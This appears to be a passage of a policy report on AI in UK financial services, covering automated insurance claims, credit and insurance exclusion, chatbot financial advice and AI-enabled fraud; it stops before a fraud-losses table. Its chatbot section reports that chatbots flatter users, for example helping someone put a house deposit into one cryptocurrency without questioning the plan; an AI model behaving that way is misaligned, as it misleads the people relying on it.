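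Suppose a washing-machine hose bursts and floods a kitchen. The customer uploads eight photographs, and ten minutes later the insurer's software offers a cash settlement of £1,370. The policy covers replacing damaged items with new ones, and the customer must pay the first £250 (the excess). The table compares the offer with what the customer would pay to put the damage right.

| Item | Automated offer | Customer's actual cost |
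|---|---|---|
| Floor and two cabinets | £1,800 | £2,250 |
| Drying the wall and replacing plasterboard | £0 | £900 |
| Deduction for assumed wear | −£180 | £0 |
| Excess | −£250 | −£250 |
| Total | £1,370 | £2,900 |

The offer is prompt, but it is £1,530 too low, for three reasons. The £180 deduction is the easiest to judge, because the policy promises new for old and the software has no evidence about the condition of these cabinets. The FCA said in its vehicle review that deductions should reflect evidence about the individual car, and the same fairness rule applies to kitchen claims.

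The software also priced the floor and cabinets at the insurer's trade rates, which are £450 lower than any price the customer can get. The FCA warned in 2025 of legal risks where cash settlements reflect discounts customers cannot get. The insurer would have a better defence if it had offered to do the repairs itself and the customer had asked for cash instead.

The other £900 is for water behind the cabinets, which no photograph could show. Missing it at first is not necessarily unfair. The insurer could ask for a damp reading, or say clearly that the offer covers only visible damage and that it will reopen the claim if more appears. It could also send the customer a list of the repairs it has priced, as one insurer in the FCA's review does. A customer who saw that the list didn't mention the wall could object without knowing how the software works.

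If the software instead classified the stain as a slow leak, which the policy excludes, the third duty would apply. Rejecting the claim would probably be unreasonable if the customer had sent a plumber's invoice for a burst hose. If a high fraud score held up the claim, the customer could not rely on the fourth duty, which applies only after the two sides have agreed terms. The first duty would still require the insurer to investigate promptly.

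The rule does not require a person to make any of these decisions, but the insurer could not escape responsibility by saying that it did not understand its own model. The Chartered Insurance Institute, a professional body, told the committee in March 2025 that firms must answer for their algorithms even when they can't fully explain a decision (Insurance Times, 2025). In its statement on AI agents, the FCA has since told firms to communicate transparently, according to *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in AI expectations* (O’Hanlon, 2026).

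### Speed and consistency

Insurers have a good case for automating simple claims. Bose told the Lords committee that customers made 900,000 home claims and 600,000 travel claims in 2024, and storms can bring many claims within days. Deloitte argues that AI triage can make claims handling more consistent. In the FCA's 2025 review, poor service was the main cause of complaints about claims, so customers with a £300 claim would probably welcome being paid correctly on the day they made it. Automation would also give staff more time for claims for house fires and medical emergencies abroad.

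Software that offered everyone its best estimate would be fairer than a claims handler who starts low and pays more to those who object, and it could help people who don't like to argue. But a mistaken standard deduction in the software can affect every claim the insurer receives, while a handler who undervalues cars affects only the claims they handle.

Insurers could get much of the benefit at less risk by letting software pay straightforward claims in full and sending proposed refusals and reductions to a person. They would still need to check the payments, since the software in the water-damage example might treat £1,370 as full payment. An experienced adjuster could value a random sample of claims without seeing the software's figures, and the insurer could then compare the two. The vehicle review suggests that many insurers do little checking of this kind, because most did not collect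 basic data on how often they raised their first offers, by how much or why.

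## How automated decisions can shut out disadvantaged customers

Financial exclusion means being unable to get suitable financial products at all, or at a manageable price. It can happen even when a lender gives a clear reason for refusing a loan or an insurer prices a policy correctly. The committee bases its warning that AI threatens disadvantaged consumers with exclusion on five sources: three written submissions, Andreeva's oral evidence, and a speech by Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive. The written submissions came from Andreeva and her co-author Breeden, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, and Finexos, a credit technology company.

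Automated decisions can exclude people in at least four ways, only some of which involve a mistake. Correcting a model helps people it misjudged, but not those whose risk really is high.

### Past decisions in the training data

Wachter told the Treasury Committee that AI predicts future decisions from past ones, so it carries old discrimination forward. How far this happens in lending depends on what the lender trains the model to predict. If the model learns to copy loan officers who turned down women who would have repaid, it will wrongly turn down similar women, and the lender will lose good customers.

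A model that predicts repayment avoids part of this problem. But a lender only has repayment records for the people it accepted. If it refused almost everyone from one neighbourhood, it has little repayment data from there, and its old mistakes can persist.

Even complete records can reflect unfairness elsewhere. People who earn less because employers discriminate against them may miss more payments, and a model would be accurate in predicting this. Andreeva said that any model built on historical data, whether AI or traditional statistics, reflects the inequalities in that data, and that AI reflects them better because it is more powerful. In its submission to the inquiry, *Treasury Committee* (2025), the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) also warned about flawed training data, but noted that insurers had dealt with the problem for decades before AI.

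### Proxies

A proxy is data that stands in for a characteristic the model was not given. The IFoA cited postcode as a proxy for ethnicity, and height or driving behaviour as proxies for gender. CPWO, an Open University research centre, pointed to part-time work, which is more common among women. Removing sex from a lender's data therefore doesn't stop a model from treating men and women differently.

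Proxies are hard to remove because many also help predict risk. An insurer that ignored postcodes would remove a proxy for ethnicity, but it would also predict claims less accurately, because theft and heavy traffic vary from place to place.

Wachter was more worried about data whose connections nobody has studied, such as workout records from a health app. In her hypothetical example, a model favours dog owners. Many London landlords don't allow pets, so a Londoner with a dog is more likely to own a home, and dog ownership becomes a proxy for wealth. She also said that AI had made redlining (denying services to whole neighbourhoods) more prevalent in finance, but she did not name a British lender or insurer that had done it.

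### Thin credit files

Lenders call a short or empty borrowing history a thin file. Many young adults and recent migrants have one, and paying rent on time often doesn't help. Credit reference agencies have traditionally collected data only on credit agreements, so rent does not typically appear, according to a Treasury minister's explanation reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Rented Housing* (2025).

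Suppose 100 applicants have no credit history, 15 of them would default, and the lender accepts a default risk of up to 10%. Because the model has no data to distinguish the applicants, it gives each a 15% risk, and the lender refuses them all. The estimate is right for the group, but 85 people who would have repaid get no loan.

Now suppose the lender obtains rent records showing that 80 of the applicants have always paid on time. Four of these 80 would default, compared with 11 of the other 20. The lender can accept the 80 at a 5% risk of default because it knows more about them, even though their finances haven't changed.

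### Finer pricing and tailored products

More information about customers can also exclude some of them. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 drivers whose claims cost an average of £300 a year, and charges them all £300 plus expenses. Using a better model, it then finds that 900 of them cost £200 each and the other 100 cost £1,200 each. If the insurer prices accordingly, it collects the same total, but 900 customers save £100 each and the other 100 pay £900 more. Some of those 100 won't be able to afford the increase and will have to give up driving, because the law requires motor insurance.

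The model is accurate in this example. The IFoA listed greater accuracy as a benefit for low-risk consumers and greater exclusion as its downside, and called the right amount of risk pooling "a key societal question". A single insurer can't easily keep pooling risk at the £300 price, because a competitor could charge the 900 drivers who are cheaper to insure £200 and leave the first insurer with the more expensive ones.

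Rathi (2024), in *Leaning in on making consumer tech a force for good*, illustrated the danger with two imaginary customers. Mo's premiums fall as insurers learn more about him. Sally, a lone mother with a long-term health condition, pays all her bills but keeps being refused, and cannot reach a person to explain that she missed one car payment because her child support came late. A human reviewer could take that explanation into account, but her health condition may still raise the cost of insuring her.

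Rathi also warned that firms might find some groups "too hard to bother with". A firm can exclude people without refusing them by designing and advertising products only for its most profitable customers, and its records of refusals would not show this. In September 2024 he said that highly personalised insurance could make some people "uninsurable", according to PYMNTS's *FCA Head Nikhil Rathi Says AI Has Benefits and Risks* (2024). Both warnings were about what could happen, and in the January speech he gave equal attention to the possible gains.

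### Equal approvals or equal errors

A lender that wants to treat two groups fairly has to decide what to equalise between them. In an invented example, 1,000 people from each group apply for the same loan. In group A, 900 would repay and 100 would default, compared with 700 and 300 in group B. In both groups, the lender's model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default.

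The error rates are equal, so a good borrower has the same 10% chance of a wrongful refusal in either group. But the lender approves 810 + 20 = 830 people in group A and only 630 + 60 = 690 in group B. The general formula is:

approval rate = 20% + (90% − 20%) × share of the group who would repay

With equal error rates, the groups' approval rates can match only if the groups have the same share of good borrowers, or if the model approves good and bad borrowers equally often, which would make it useless. Even a perfect model would approve 90% of group A and 70% of group B.

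To equalise approvals, the lender could approve another 140 people in group B. Only 70 of the 310 people it had refused in that group would have repaid, so at least half of the new loans must go to people who will default. The model can't identify all 70. Suppose it identifies 50 of them, so the other 90 new loans default. Alternatively, the lender could refuse another 140 people in group A, of whom, say, 128 would have repaid.

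| Lender's choice | Approved in A | Approved in B | Good borrowers refused in A | Good borrowers refused in B | Defaults in A | Defaults in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 830 | 690 | 90 | 70 | 20 | 60 |
| Equal approvals, more loans in B | 830 | 830 | 90 | 20 | 20 | 150 |
| Equal approvals, fewer loans in A | 690 | 690 | 218 | 70 | 8 | 60 |

When error rates are equal for both groups, members of group B are nearly twice as likely as members of group A to be turned down. Lending more to group B helps 50 good borrowers, but it also leaves 90 more people with debts they can't repay, and the lender bears the losses. Lending less to group A hurts 128 good borrowers and helps nobody in group B.

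Another drawback of equal error rates is that group A's borrowers subsidise group B's if everyone pays the same interest rate, because 2.4% of approved borrowers default in group A and 8.7% in group B. The lender could instead set one maximum risk of default for everybody, but it would then usually refuse a larger share of group B's applicants who would repay. All these choices take the groups' default rates as given, although past discrimination may have helped cause the difference.

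Andreeva told the committee that there were 20 fairness metrics besides equal approval, and asked for guidance on what firms may do. Wachter wanted bias testing to be mandatory. She said her research found that two-thirds of the most common tests did not comply with UK and European discrimination law, mostly because developers had designed them for the United States. She recommended conditional demographic disparity, a test she helped create, which compares how groups fare among applicants who are alike in relevant ways. Amazon and IBM have adopted it, and a Dutch organisation used it to uncover discrimination in student finance. Such a test can reveal a gap between groups, but somebody still has to decide which of the drawbacks in the table is acceptable.

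### What UK studies have found

The best UK evidence on unequal outcomes concerns car insurance. The charity Citizens Advice analysed 18,000 insurance costs reported by people who sought its help with debt in 2021. People of colour paid an average of £250 a year more than white people. The charity also compared prices in eight postcodes and found they were at least £280 higher where a high proportion of residents were people of colour.

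The charity's later analysis, covering 20,495 people, put the gap at £307 after adjusting for gender, age, income and disability. It had no data on claims and did not adjust for location, so it could not show whether the people who paid more also cost more to insure. People seeking debt advice may also differ from other drivers.

BBC Verify requested insurance quotes for the same invented motorist at 6,000 English addresses, so differences between drivers could not affect the prices. Quotes were a third higher in some of the areas with the largest minority ethnic populations, according to Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance*. The BBC also took crime and accident levels into account but did not have the insurers' own risk estimates.

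In December 2025, the FCA attributed most of the "ethnicity penalty" in car insurance to claims costs, as Croucher (2025) reported in *FCA Links Car Insurance 'Ethnicity Penalty' To Claims Rates*. The underlying study, *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales* by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, used 6.1 million policies from insurers with 57% of the UK market. It matched each policy to the ethnic make-up of a neighbourhood of 1,000 to 3,000 residents, then estimated how premiums varied with the minority share of the population after allowing for the insurer's expected claims cost, the customer's age, the type of policy and whether the area was urban.

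| Area | Residents from minority ethnic backgrounds | Average premium | Difference left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 |
| Bristol | 22% | £515 | £14 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

Without these adjustments, the difference for Luton was almost £300. In the FCA's commentary, *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity*, Reynolds says the regulator does not know what causes the difference that remains after adjustment, and probably can't find out. Insurers may, for example, count motoring convictions separately from expected claims, or charge extra where they have little data and are less sure of the risk.

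Expected claims cost is itself an output of insurers' models, so if those models exaggerated the risk in areas with large minority populations, the study would attribute the overcharge to higher risk. Barakov and colleagues compared expected costs with actual claims and found that the gap in pounds was broadly constant across most areas, and was a smaller share of expected cost where the minority population was larger. This is reassuring, but 53% of the actual claims figures were missing or zero, so they could not repeat the main analysis using actual claims. The data also underrepresented areas with large minority populations.

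In The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*, James Dalton of the Association of British Insurers responded that insurers never use ethnicity to set prices. He said that two people of different ethnicities in the same postcode would pay the same if everything else about them was equal. His response addresses the direct use of ethnicity, but not the complaint about proxies, which is that people of different ethnicities tend to live in different postcodes.

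Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Driving Change Policy Ideas to Tackle the Car Insurance Poverty Premium* (2025) cites University of Bristol research showing that low-income households can pay over £300 a year extra for car insurance, and almost £400 if they also have to pay monthly.

Mortgage pricing looks more equal. In *An empirical analysis of pricing differences by demographic characteristics*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons, Charles and colleagues (2025) modelled interest rates by ethnicity, sex, sexual orientation and health. They found no differences after allowing for risk and type of mortgage, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes AI research note on price differences by demographic characteristics* (2025). But the groups tended to have different types of mortgage, and a study of prices paid leaves out people who could not get a mortgage.

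None of these studies separates the effect of AI from that of older pricing methods. The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2023), which advises the FCA on consumers' interests, considered bias likely because algorithms use historical data and proxies. Its review found strong anecdotal evidence but could not establish for certain that algorithmic decisions were the cause.

### When an unequal outcome is unlawful

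The Equality Act 2010 prohibits lenders from discriminating directly or indirectly against people with protected characteristics, as the barristers' chambers 42BR explains in *Mortgage Lenders Beware*. The same applies to insurers. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race, sex or disability. Indirect discrimination is more relevant to proxies, and a court would examine three points:

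1. The firm applies a neutral practice to everyone, such as pricing by postcode.
2. The practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and puts the customer who is complaining at that disadvantage.
3. The firm cannot show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

A firm can discriminate without intending to, so Citizens Advice's *People of colour still paying £250 more on car insurance per year* argues that insurers could be discriminating even if they hold no data on ethnicity.

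Suppose a Black driver in Luton challenges an insurer's use of postcodes. The practice is neutral, and evidence like the FCA's could help show that it disadvantages Black drivers as a group. The case would then probably depend on whether the insurer could justify the practice. Matching premiums to the cost of claims is very likely a legitimate aim, and the insurer could use its claims records to defend most of the difference in premiums, but it would have more trouble defending any part that claims did not explain. The court would also ask whether the insurer could have achieved its aim with less effect on minority customers, for instance by relying more on individual driving records. The £28 in the FCA study is an average across insurers, so it doesn't show that any particular insurer broke the law.

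The Equality Act does not protect people simply for being poor, having little credit history or not owning a dog. Sally, Rathi's hypothetical customer, might have a claim if her health condition counts as a disability, or because she is a lone parent and most lone parents are women. A single man with the same income and the same missed payment would find it harder to establish a claim.

### Testing for bias without the data

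A firm needs some information about its customers' ethnicity to find out whether a practice disadvantages an ethnic group. When the FCA asked major motor insurers how they knew their pricing was lawful, they replied that they did not collect or use such data. They also described other steps they took, and the FCA saw no sign of illegal discrimination in their answers. An insurer that doesn't hold the data can't use ethnicity directly, but it also can't measure the effect of a proxy for ethnicity.

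Andreeva said that banks had stopped collecting sensitive data other than age and gender because they feared accusations of discrimination. She also thought that equality law forbids using protected characteristics for monitoring. That reading is open to doubt, because the law is aimed at how firms treat people, and counting how many applicants from each group get a loan does not in itself treat anyone worse. But practitioners had told her that banks would be reluctant to ask customers for the information even if the law clearly allowed it, because they would worry about seeming unethical.

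The IFoA agreed that correcting bias often requires data that firms lack. Andreeva suggested that lenders could test their models on a shared "golden sample" of records that include protected characteristics, without having to ask their own customers about them. Firms could also use census data, as the FCA did for car insurance. This is cheaper, but census data describes neighbourhoods, so it can't show whether a lender treats an Asian applicant differently from a white applicant next door.

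### New data that brings people in

Better models can also reduce exclusion, especially for people with little credit history. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness for the regulators saw an opportunity for machine learning to bring previously excluded people into the credit market. Andreeva favoured exploring alternative data for groups that lenders serve poorly.

Open banking, which lets customers share their bank transactions with a lender, is one source of such data. A renter with no credit history can then show regular pay and on-time rent. ClearScore's *The future of the UK credit market* says that up to 60% of people who currently receive no credit offers may be creditworthy when lenders use richer data like this. It also reports that some lenders using open banking approved 25% more near-prime borrowers (those just below the usual standard) without a rise in arrears.

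ClearScore runs a credit marketplace, so it gains when lenders approve more people. "Up to 60%" is an upper limit, and "may be creditworthy" is a prediction about people most of whom have not yet had the loans. The result on arrears is stronger because it concerns actual borrowers, but people who agree to share their bank records may be more reliable than those who refuse. If sharing becomes normal, lenders may treat refusal as a bad sign, which would make it harder for people who value their privacy to borrow.

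Finer pricing can also help people in groups that pay a lot. Drivers aged 17 to 24 paid an average of £1,019 in the FCA's data. Lawrence told the committee that careful young drivers were getting better deals with in-car devices that monitor their driving. But if the insurer also charges more for driving at night, a careful 20-year-old who works night shifts at a hospital could lose some or all of the saving.

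## Financial advice from general-purpose chatbots

Only about 9% of UK consumers get traditional financial advice, according to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA commissioned from Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. Some of the rest now ask general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which cost little or nothing and answer at any hour. The committee is concerned that these answers are unregulated and can mislead the people who rely on them.

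### How an answer can mislead

A chatbot can get tax rules wrong because they may have changed since its model's training text was collected. In November 2025 the government announced that, from April 2027, savers under 65 would be able to put no more than £12,000 a year into cash ISAs (tax-free savings accounts), out of a total ISA allowance of £20,000. A model trained before the announcement has learned that the whole £20,000 can go into cash. Many chatbots can search the web for the current rule, but the search may return a page written for an earlier tax year.

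An answer can also be accurate but unsuitable for the person who asked. Suppose someone asks where to put £5,000, and the chatbot lists the best savings accounts. If they owe £5,000 on a credit card at 25% interest, the debt costs about £1,250 a year, far more than a savings account would pay. A chatbot can ask about debts, but no rule requires it to, and the user may not realise that the debt matters.

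Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of answers, and people often prefer answers that support what they already think. Someone who says they plan to put a house deposit into a single cryptocurrency may get tips on choosing an exchange, when a more useful reply would ask how soon they want to buy the house.

Chatbots present wrong figures as fluently as right ones, so users can't spot errors from the tone. In the survey for the Mills Review, 75% of AI users trusted AI to explain things clearly, but only 23% trusted it to avoid misleading information. Most users are therefore wary in general, but this doesn't help them identify specific errors.

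The consumer group Which? found that chatbots gave inaccurate financial advice, according to a House of Lords question of 18 November 2025 reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services* (2025). Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, accepted in reply that many people lack support with financial decisions and increasingly turn to chatbots for it.

Findings about particular chatbots go out of date quickly. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models (the most capable kind) between late 2025 and July 2026, and newer models should make fewer mistakes about allowances and tax rates. But greater accuracy alone would not fix the credit card example, because every fact in that answer was right.

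### A question about a pension transfer

Suppose a 58-year-old woman has a workplace pension that will pay her £9,000 a year for life from age 65, rising with prices. The scheme offers to transfer £170,000 into a pension pot of her own if she gives up this income. She tells a chatbot that she would like to invest the money herself and asks whether the offer is good.

The chatbot might reply that £170,000 is almost 19 times the yearly pension and that, with sensible investments, the pot should last past age 100. The table assumes she takes £9,000 a year in today's money from age 65, and shows how much the pot's lifespan depends on the assumed return.

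| Yearly return after inflation and charges | Pot at 65, in today's money | Age when the pot runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £170,000 | 83 |
| 1% | £182,000 | 87 |
| 3% | £209,000 | Over 100 |

The chatbot's arithmetic is correct for a return of 3%. But if she transfers, she risks lower returns, whereas the scheme would pay her a pension for life. The answer also leaves out her other income, her health, and whether she has a husband who would receive part of the scheme's pension after her death. Transferring could be a good idea if she is in poor health, but a bad one if she has a dependent husband.

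An authorised adviser could not leave these matters out. The FCA's rules and guidance tell an adviser in this situation to:

1. collect information about the client's finances, aims, experience and ability to bear losses;
2. start by assuming that giving up a guaranteed pension is unsuitable;
3. compare the offer with the cost of buying the same income elsewhere; and
4. recommend the transfer only if it suits the client, and explain why in writing.

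She could not transfer on the chatbot's advice alone, because the law requires people to take authorised advice before giving up guaranteed pension benefits worth more than £30,000. No such requirement protects someone who follows a chatbot's advice to cash in an ordinary pension pot or sell all their shares after the market falls.

### Why chatbots fall outside the perimeter

Regulated advice, broadly, is a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. Guidance gives information or narrows the options without making a personal recommendation. For example, "Shares usually beat cash over 20 years but can fall sharply" is guidance, while "With your income and no debts, you should move £8,000 into this fund" is advice.

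A firm falls inside the regulatory perimeter if it carries on a listed activity, such as advising, in relation to a listed product "by way of business", which Mills explains as meaning continuously and for commercial purposes. The FCA noted in its March 2026 perimeter report that the government and Parliament decide what goes on the lists, and that AI was making the perimeter harder to define. The FCA can recommend changes, and its chief executive discusses the perimeter with a Treasury minister once a year. HM Treasury (2026) published the record of their fifth such meeting, held on 30 April 2026.

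The FCA places general-purpose chatbots outside its regulatory perimeter because they aren't set up to help people with financial advice. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, these tools respond to prompts on many topics, whereas a tool deployed specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. The same fund recommendation could therefore be regulated advice in an investment app but unregulated in ChatGPT.

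Insurance Post's *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT* reports an exchange between David Geale of the FCA and a House of Lords committee on 2 September 2026. A peer pointed out that ChatGPT was taking over some of the work of price comparison websites, which the FCA regulates. Geale replied that the two differ because the websites earn money from what their customers do, and customers can't yet carry out transactions through AI. He accepted that things get "blurry" when people use a chatbot for a recommendation.

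If someone loses £40,000 because an authorised adviser broke the suitability rules (the duties to learn about a client and recommend only what suits them), they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. If the firm has collapsed, they may be able to claim from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which covers customers of failed authorised firms up to a limit.

A chatbot user has none of these protections and would probably have to sue a technology company whose terms warn against relying on its answers. Mills says consumer protection law may provide redress in some cases, but cites a 2025 Law Commission paper that found the law's effectiveness can depend on context and the law may need reform.

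### Whether a personal recommendation is already regulated advice

Some lawyers doubt that chatbots are outside the regulatory perimeter. Gareth Fatchett, a solicitor, argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026) that the FCA's position deserves serious scrutiny. He tested it by asking several widely available models for specific financial advice, though he also acknowledges "genuine legal complications".

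The content of a chatbot's answer can meet the definition of advice. A suggestion of "a global index fund" is probably guidance because it names only a type of investment, but a chatbot can also name one company's fund and say why it suits the user. For a company without FCA authorisation, the legal definition is wider than a personal recommendation and includes advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, even if it is not tailored to anyone.

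Using software to write the answer doesn't exempt the chatbot company from regulation. The FCA accepts that a purpose-built tool can give regulated advice, and Mills says that the same tests apply whatever technology a firm uses. Geale's point about transactions doesn't settle the matter either, because a human adviser who charges by the hour and never places a trade still needs authorisation.

The argument is weakest on the "by way of business" test. A chatbot company runs its service continuously and charges many of its users, which seems to fit Mills's description. But a court might decide that the company's business is selling a general tool and that investment advice is a by-product. It might also have to decide whether a company based abroad is giving the advice in the UK. The company's defence would weaken if it took payment for steering users towards particular products, and Mills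 expects referral deals and paid placement to develop.

The FCA's position depends heavily on how a court would read the business test, at least where a chatbot recommends a named investment. Mills asked the FCA to have lawyers examine how that test applies to general-purpose tools, which suggests the answer is not obvious.

Even if Fatchett is right, people who have already lost money would gain little, because the ombudsman and the compensation scheme generally cover only authorised firms. The FCA could act against the company, since carrying on a regulated activity without authorisation is a criminal offence.

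### How many people ask chatbots about money

Estimates of how many people use AI for financial advice differ widely. ITPro's *FCA recommends expanded powers to boost financial services AI regulation* cites a 2025 Lloyds survey in which 56% of adults, or about 28 million people, said they had done so in the previous 12 months. ChatGPT was the most popular choice.

For the Mills Review, Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 UK bank customers online in April 2026. Of the 92% who carried out at least one personal finance task, such as budgeting or investing, 16% used AI to help. Lloyds's figure is higher but older, so growth in use can't explain the gap. The difference in wording probably does, since someone who once asked ChatGPT what an ISA is could reasonably say yes to Lloyds and no to Yonder.

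The Yonder survey also shows which tasks people use AI for.

| Task | Share of people doing the task who use AI |
|---|---|
| Reviewing investments | 20% |
| Managing debt | 17% |
| Tax planning | 16% |
| Managing savings | 12% |
| Bills and subscriptions | 7% |

Most people who use AI for their finances use it to summarise, explain and compare, and make the final decision themselves. But 24% of users have uploaded personal data or documents, such as bank statements. An answer based on someone's bank statements is more likely to suit them, but it also looks more like regulated advice.

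Of the people surveyed, 26% agreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice, and 36% disagreed. Among those already using AI for financial services, 57% agreed. Mills classed 7% of consumers as vulnerable to over-reliance because they lack confidence in using AI but tend to trust its output.

Many people also misunderstand how they are protected. Only 40% in the Yonder survey knew that they would have no formal route to redress if a general-purpose chatbot's financial advice went wrong. The FCA found similar confusion in July 2026 when it surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. Of these, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, 32% wrongly expected compensation from the ombudsman or the compensation scheme, and 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on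 AI.

The FCA also reported that four in five of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing. That figure comes from young people who are interested in investing, so it is weak evidence about the wider public. The published results of both surveys cover use, trust and understanding, but not how many people have lost or made money by following a chatbot's advice.

### The case for free answers

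For most people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no advice. Mills reports that about £300bn sits in low-interest accounts, and that 61% of people with at least £10,000 to invest keep three-quarters or more of it in cash. Someone with £15,000 in an account paying 1% could earn another £450 a year by moving it to one paying 4%. An adviser's fee could easily use up that gain, but a chatbot can explain the choice for free and answer follow-up questions they might be embarrassed to ask a professional.

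Authorised firms have found it hard to fill this gap. Under a scheme called targeted support, they can now make recommendations designed for groups of consumers with common characteristics, such as people of a certain age with a lot of cash. They complained to Mills that they can't offer the same personal help as unregulated chatbots. Their complaint is partly commercial, but Mills agreed that personalised answers from AI could reach people who can't get traditional advice and would gain little from targeted support. Leaders of wealth and advice firms also welcomed the review's ideas for using AI to cut the cost of advice, according to Investment Week's *FCA’s AI review welcomed as opportunity to close 'advice gap'* (2026).

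The case for free answers is strongest where a mistake is easy to undo. A saver who picks a mediocre account can move the money again next month, but someone who cashes in a pension may face a tax bill they can't reverse. The Yonder figures complicate this argument, because people use AI more for investments and debt than for savings. That may well be because they most need help with those decisions and can least afford it.

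Requiring chatbot companies to become authorised could also backfire. A company might block questions about money instead, and the person with £15,000 in a poor account would lose a useful source of help. A narrower rule might require a chatbot to send users to an authorised adviser before an irreversible step, but still let it explain savings accounts.

### The perimeter review

Mills recommended that the FCA review the scale and effects of general-purpose chatbots outside the regulatory perimeter. The review would cover savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and examine the risk of harm and the implications for competition and innovation. The FCA would then choose between changing its guidance, recommending a new perimeter to the government, and leaving things as they are.

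The Mills Review, published on 6 July 2026, proposes in one passage that the FCA conduct a review within three to six months. Another passage proposes that the FCA finish it in that time, which would mean by 6 January 2027 at the latest. Mills also pointed to the Designated Activities Regime, under which the Treasury can regulate a specific activity without requiring the company to become an authorised firm.

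The FCA has been slow to commit itself. Its chair, Ashley Alder, praised the report in the FCA's announcement but did not promise a perimeter review. In early September Geale told the Lords only that the FCA needed to monitor the matter "very closely", and on 10 September the regulator was still considering whether to hold a review, according to Hughes (2026), in *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution*. On 19 October Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said it was building six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The article does not identify the seventh or mention any decision to move the perimeter.

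In the same speech, Rusu called on AI providers to add "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to financial information and advice (Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*). The request has no deadline, and Geale had told the Lords that the FCA can impose requirements only on regulated firms.

The usefulness of any disclaimer would depend heavily on its wording. In the FCA's survey, 73% of young investors already knew that AI can be inaccurate, so most of them would learn nothing new from the usual warning that a chatbot "can make mistakes". A statement that they will get no compensation if the advice is bad would correct a mistake that about a third of them make, but the woman with the workplace pension still wouldn't learn from it what the chatbot had failed to ask her.

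### The Online Safety Act

The government also plans to bring AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces. The FCA welcomed the plan in its response to the committee and said it would work with the government and Ofcom to make the regulation effective, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

The Act mainly covers illegal content and material harmful to children. It could therefore help against scams, but an unintentional error about a tax allowance falls into neither category. Unless the government adds duties about financial information, a chatbot could recommend the wrong pension without breaching the Act.

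## Fraud carried out with AI

Fraudsters can deliberately mislead people using the same kind of AI model behind chatbots that accidentally get tax rules wrong. The committee's cautious warning about this relies on four written submissions, from the City of London Corporation (which governs the financial district and oversees its police force), the Open University's Centre for the Public Understanding of Finance, We Fight Fraud and Tunic Pay. The last two sell anti-fraud services, so they see a lot of fraud but also benefit when banks worry about it.

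Better evidence has appeared since the committee reported. In March, the National Assessment Centre (2026), part of the National Crime Agency, concluded that criminals were using generative AI to enhance existing frauds rather than create entirely new ones.

### What AI changes at each stage of a scam

Criminals already trade stolen personal data, and AI can quickly sort through it to pick targets and suggest a story to suit each person. It also makes less promising targets worth approaching, because each approach costs less. Suppose one approach in 1,000 succeeds and brings in £2,000, so the average approach earns £2. If a criminal pays someone £3 to write to each target and answer replies, the scam loses money. If software does the work for 10p, the scam makes £1.90 per approach, and it would still make a profit if public warnings cut the success rate to one in 10,000.

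Fraudsters often first contact people through phishing messages, which trick them into giving away passwords or bank details. Language models can write these messages without the clumsy English that used to give many of them away. The National Assessment Centre thinks it "highly likely" that these models are helping phishing grow significantly in volume and sophistication. In British intelligence assessments, that phrase means a probability of roughly 80% to 90%, so this is an expert judgement rather than a count of messages.

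AI probably helps fraudsters most in winning the victim's trust. Investment fraud makes up the largest share of reports in which victims mention AI, according to the City of London Police, which leads on fraud nationally. One victim invested after seeing a video in which a celebrity appeared to endorse the investment. The victim was then shown a platform with rising profits and encouraged to invest more, but later found warnings that the video was probably AI-generated. Fraudsters can also gain trust by cloning the voice of a victim's relative and calling to say they need money urgently. Romance fraud may take months of messages, and automating the conversation lets one criminal write to far more victims at once.

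Criminals can also use faked video to target a single company. In a case from February 2024, a finance worker joined a video meeting with deepfakes of colleagues and transferred £20m to criminals.

AI can matter more when a criminal tries to get into a victim's account than when the victim makes the payment. Some victims told the police they believed criminals had used a cloned voice to get past telephone banking checks.

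The criminal then needs accounts to move the money through. Some belong to money mules, people who let others use their accounts, and others are opened under invented identities. AI can help produce false identity documents and fake faces for the checks banks carry out when someone opens an account online. *Cifas analysis shows UK needs better detection for record identity fraud* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that identity fraud made up a record share of cases filed with Cifas, a fraud-prevention service whose members share records of suspected fraud, and that mule cases rose sharply.

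Oliver Little of the City of London Police told London Assembly members in March 2026 that technology lets fraudsters reach many more people, but that plenty of "basic frauds" still work, according to EC1 Echo's *Londoners disproportionately targeted by online fraudsters*.

### UK fraud losses by type

The banks' figures separate unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal makes the payment, from authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which the criminal tricks the victim into making it. The table combines UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) with the half-year figures in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

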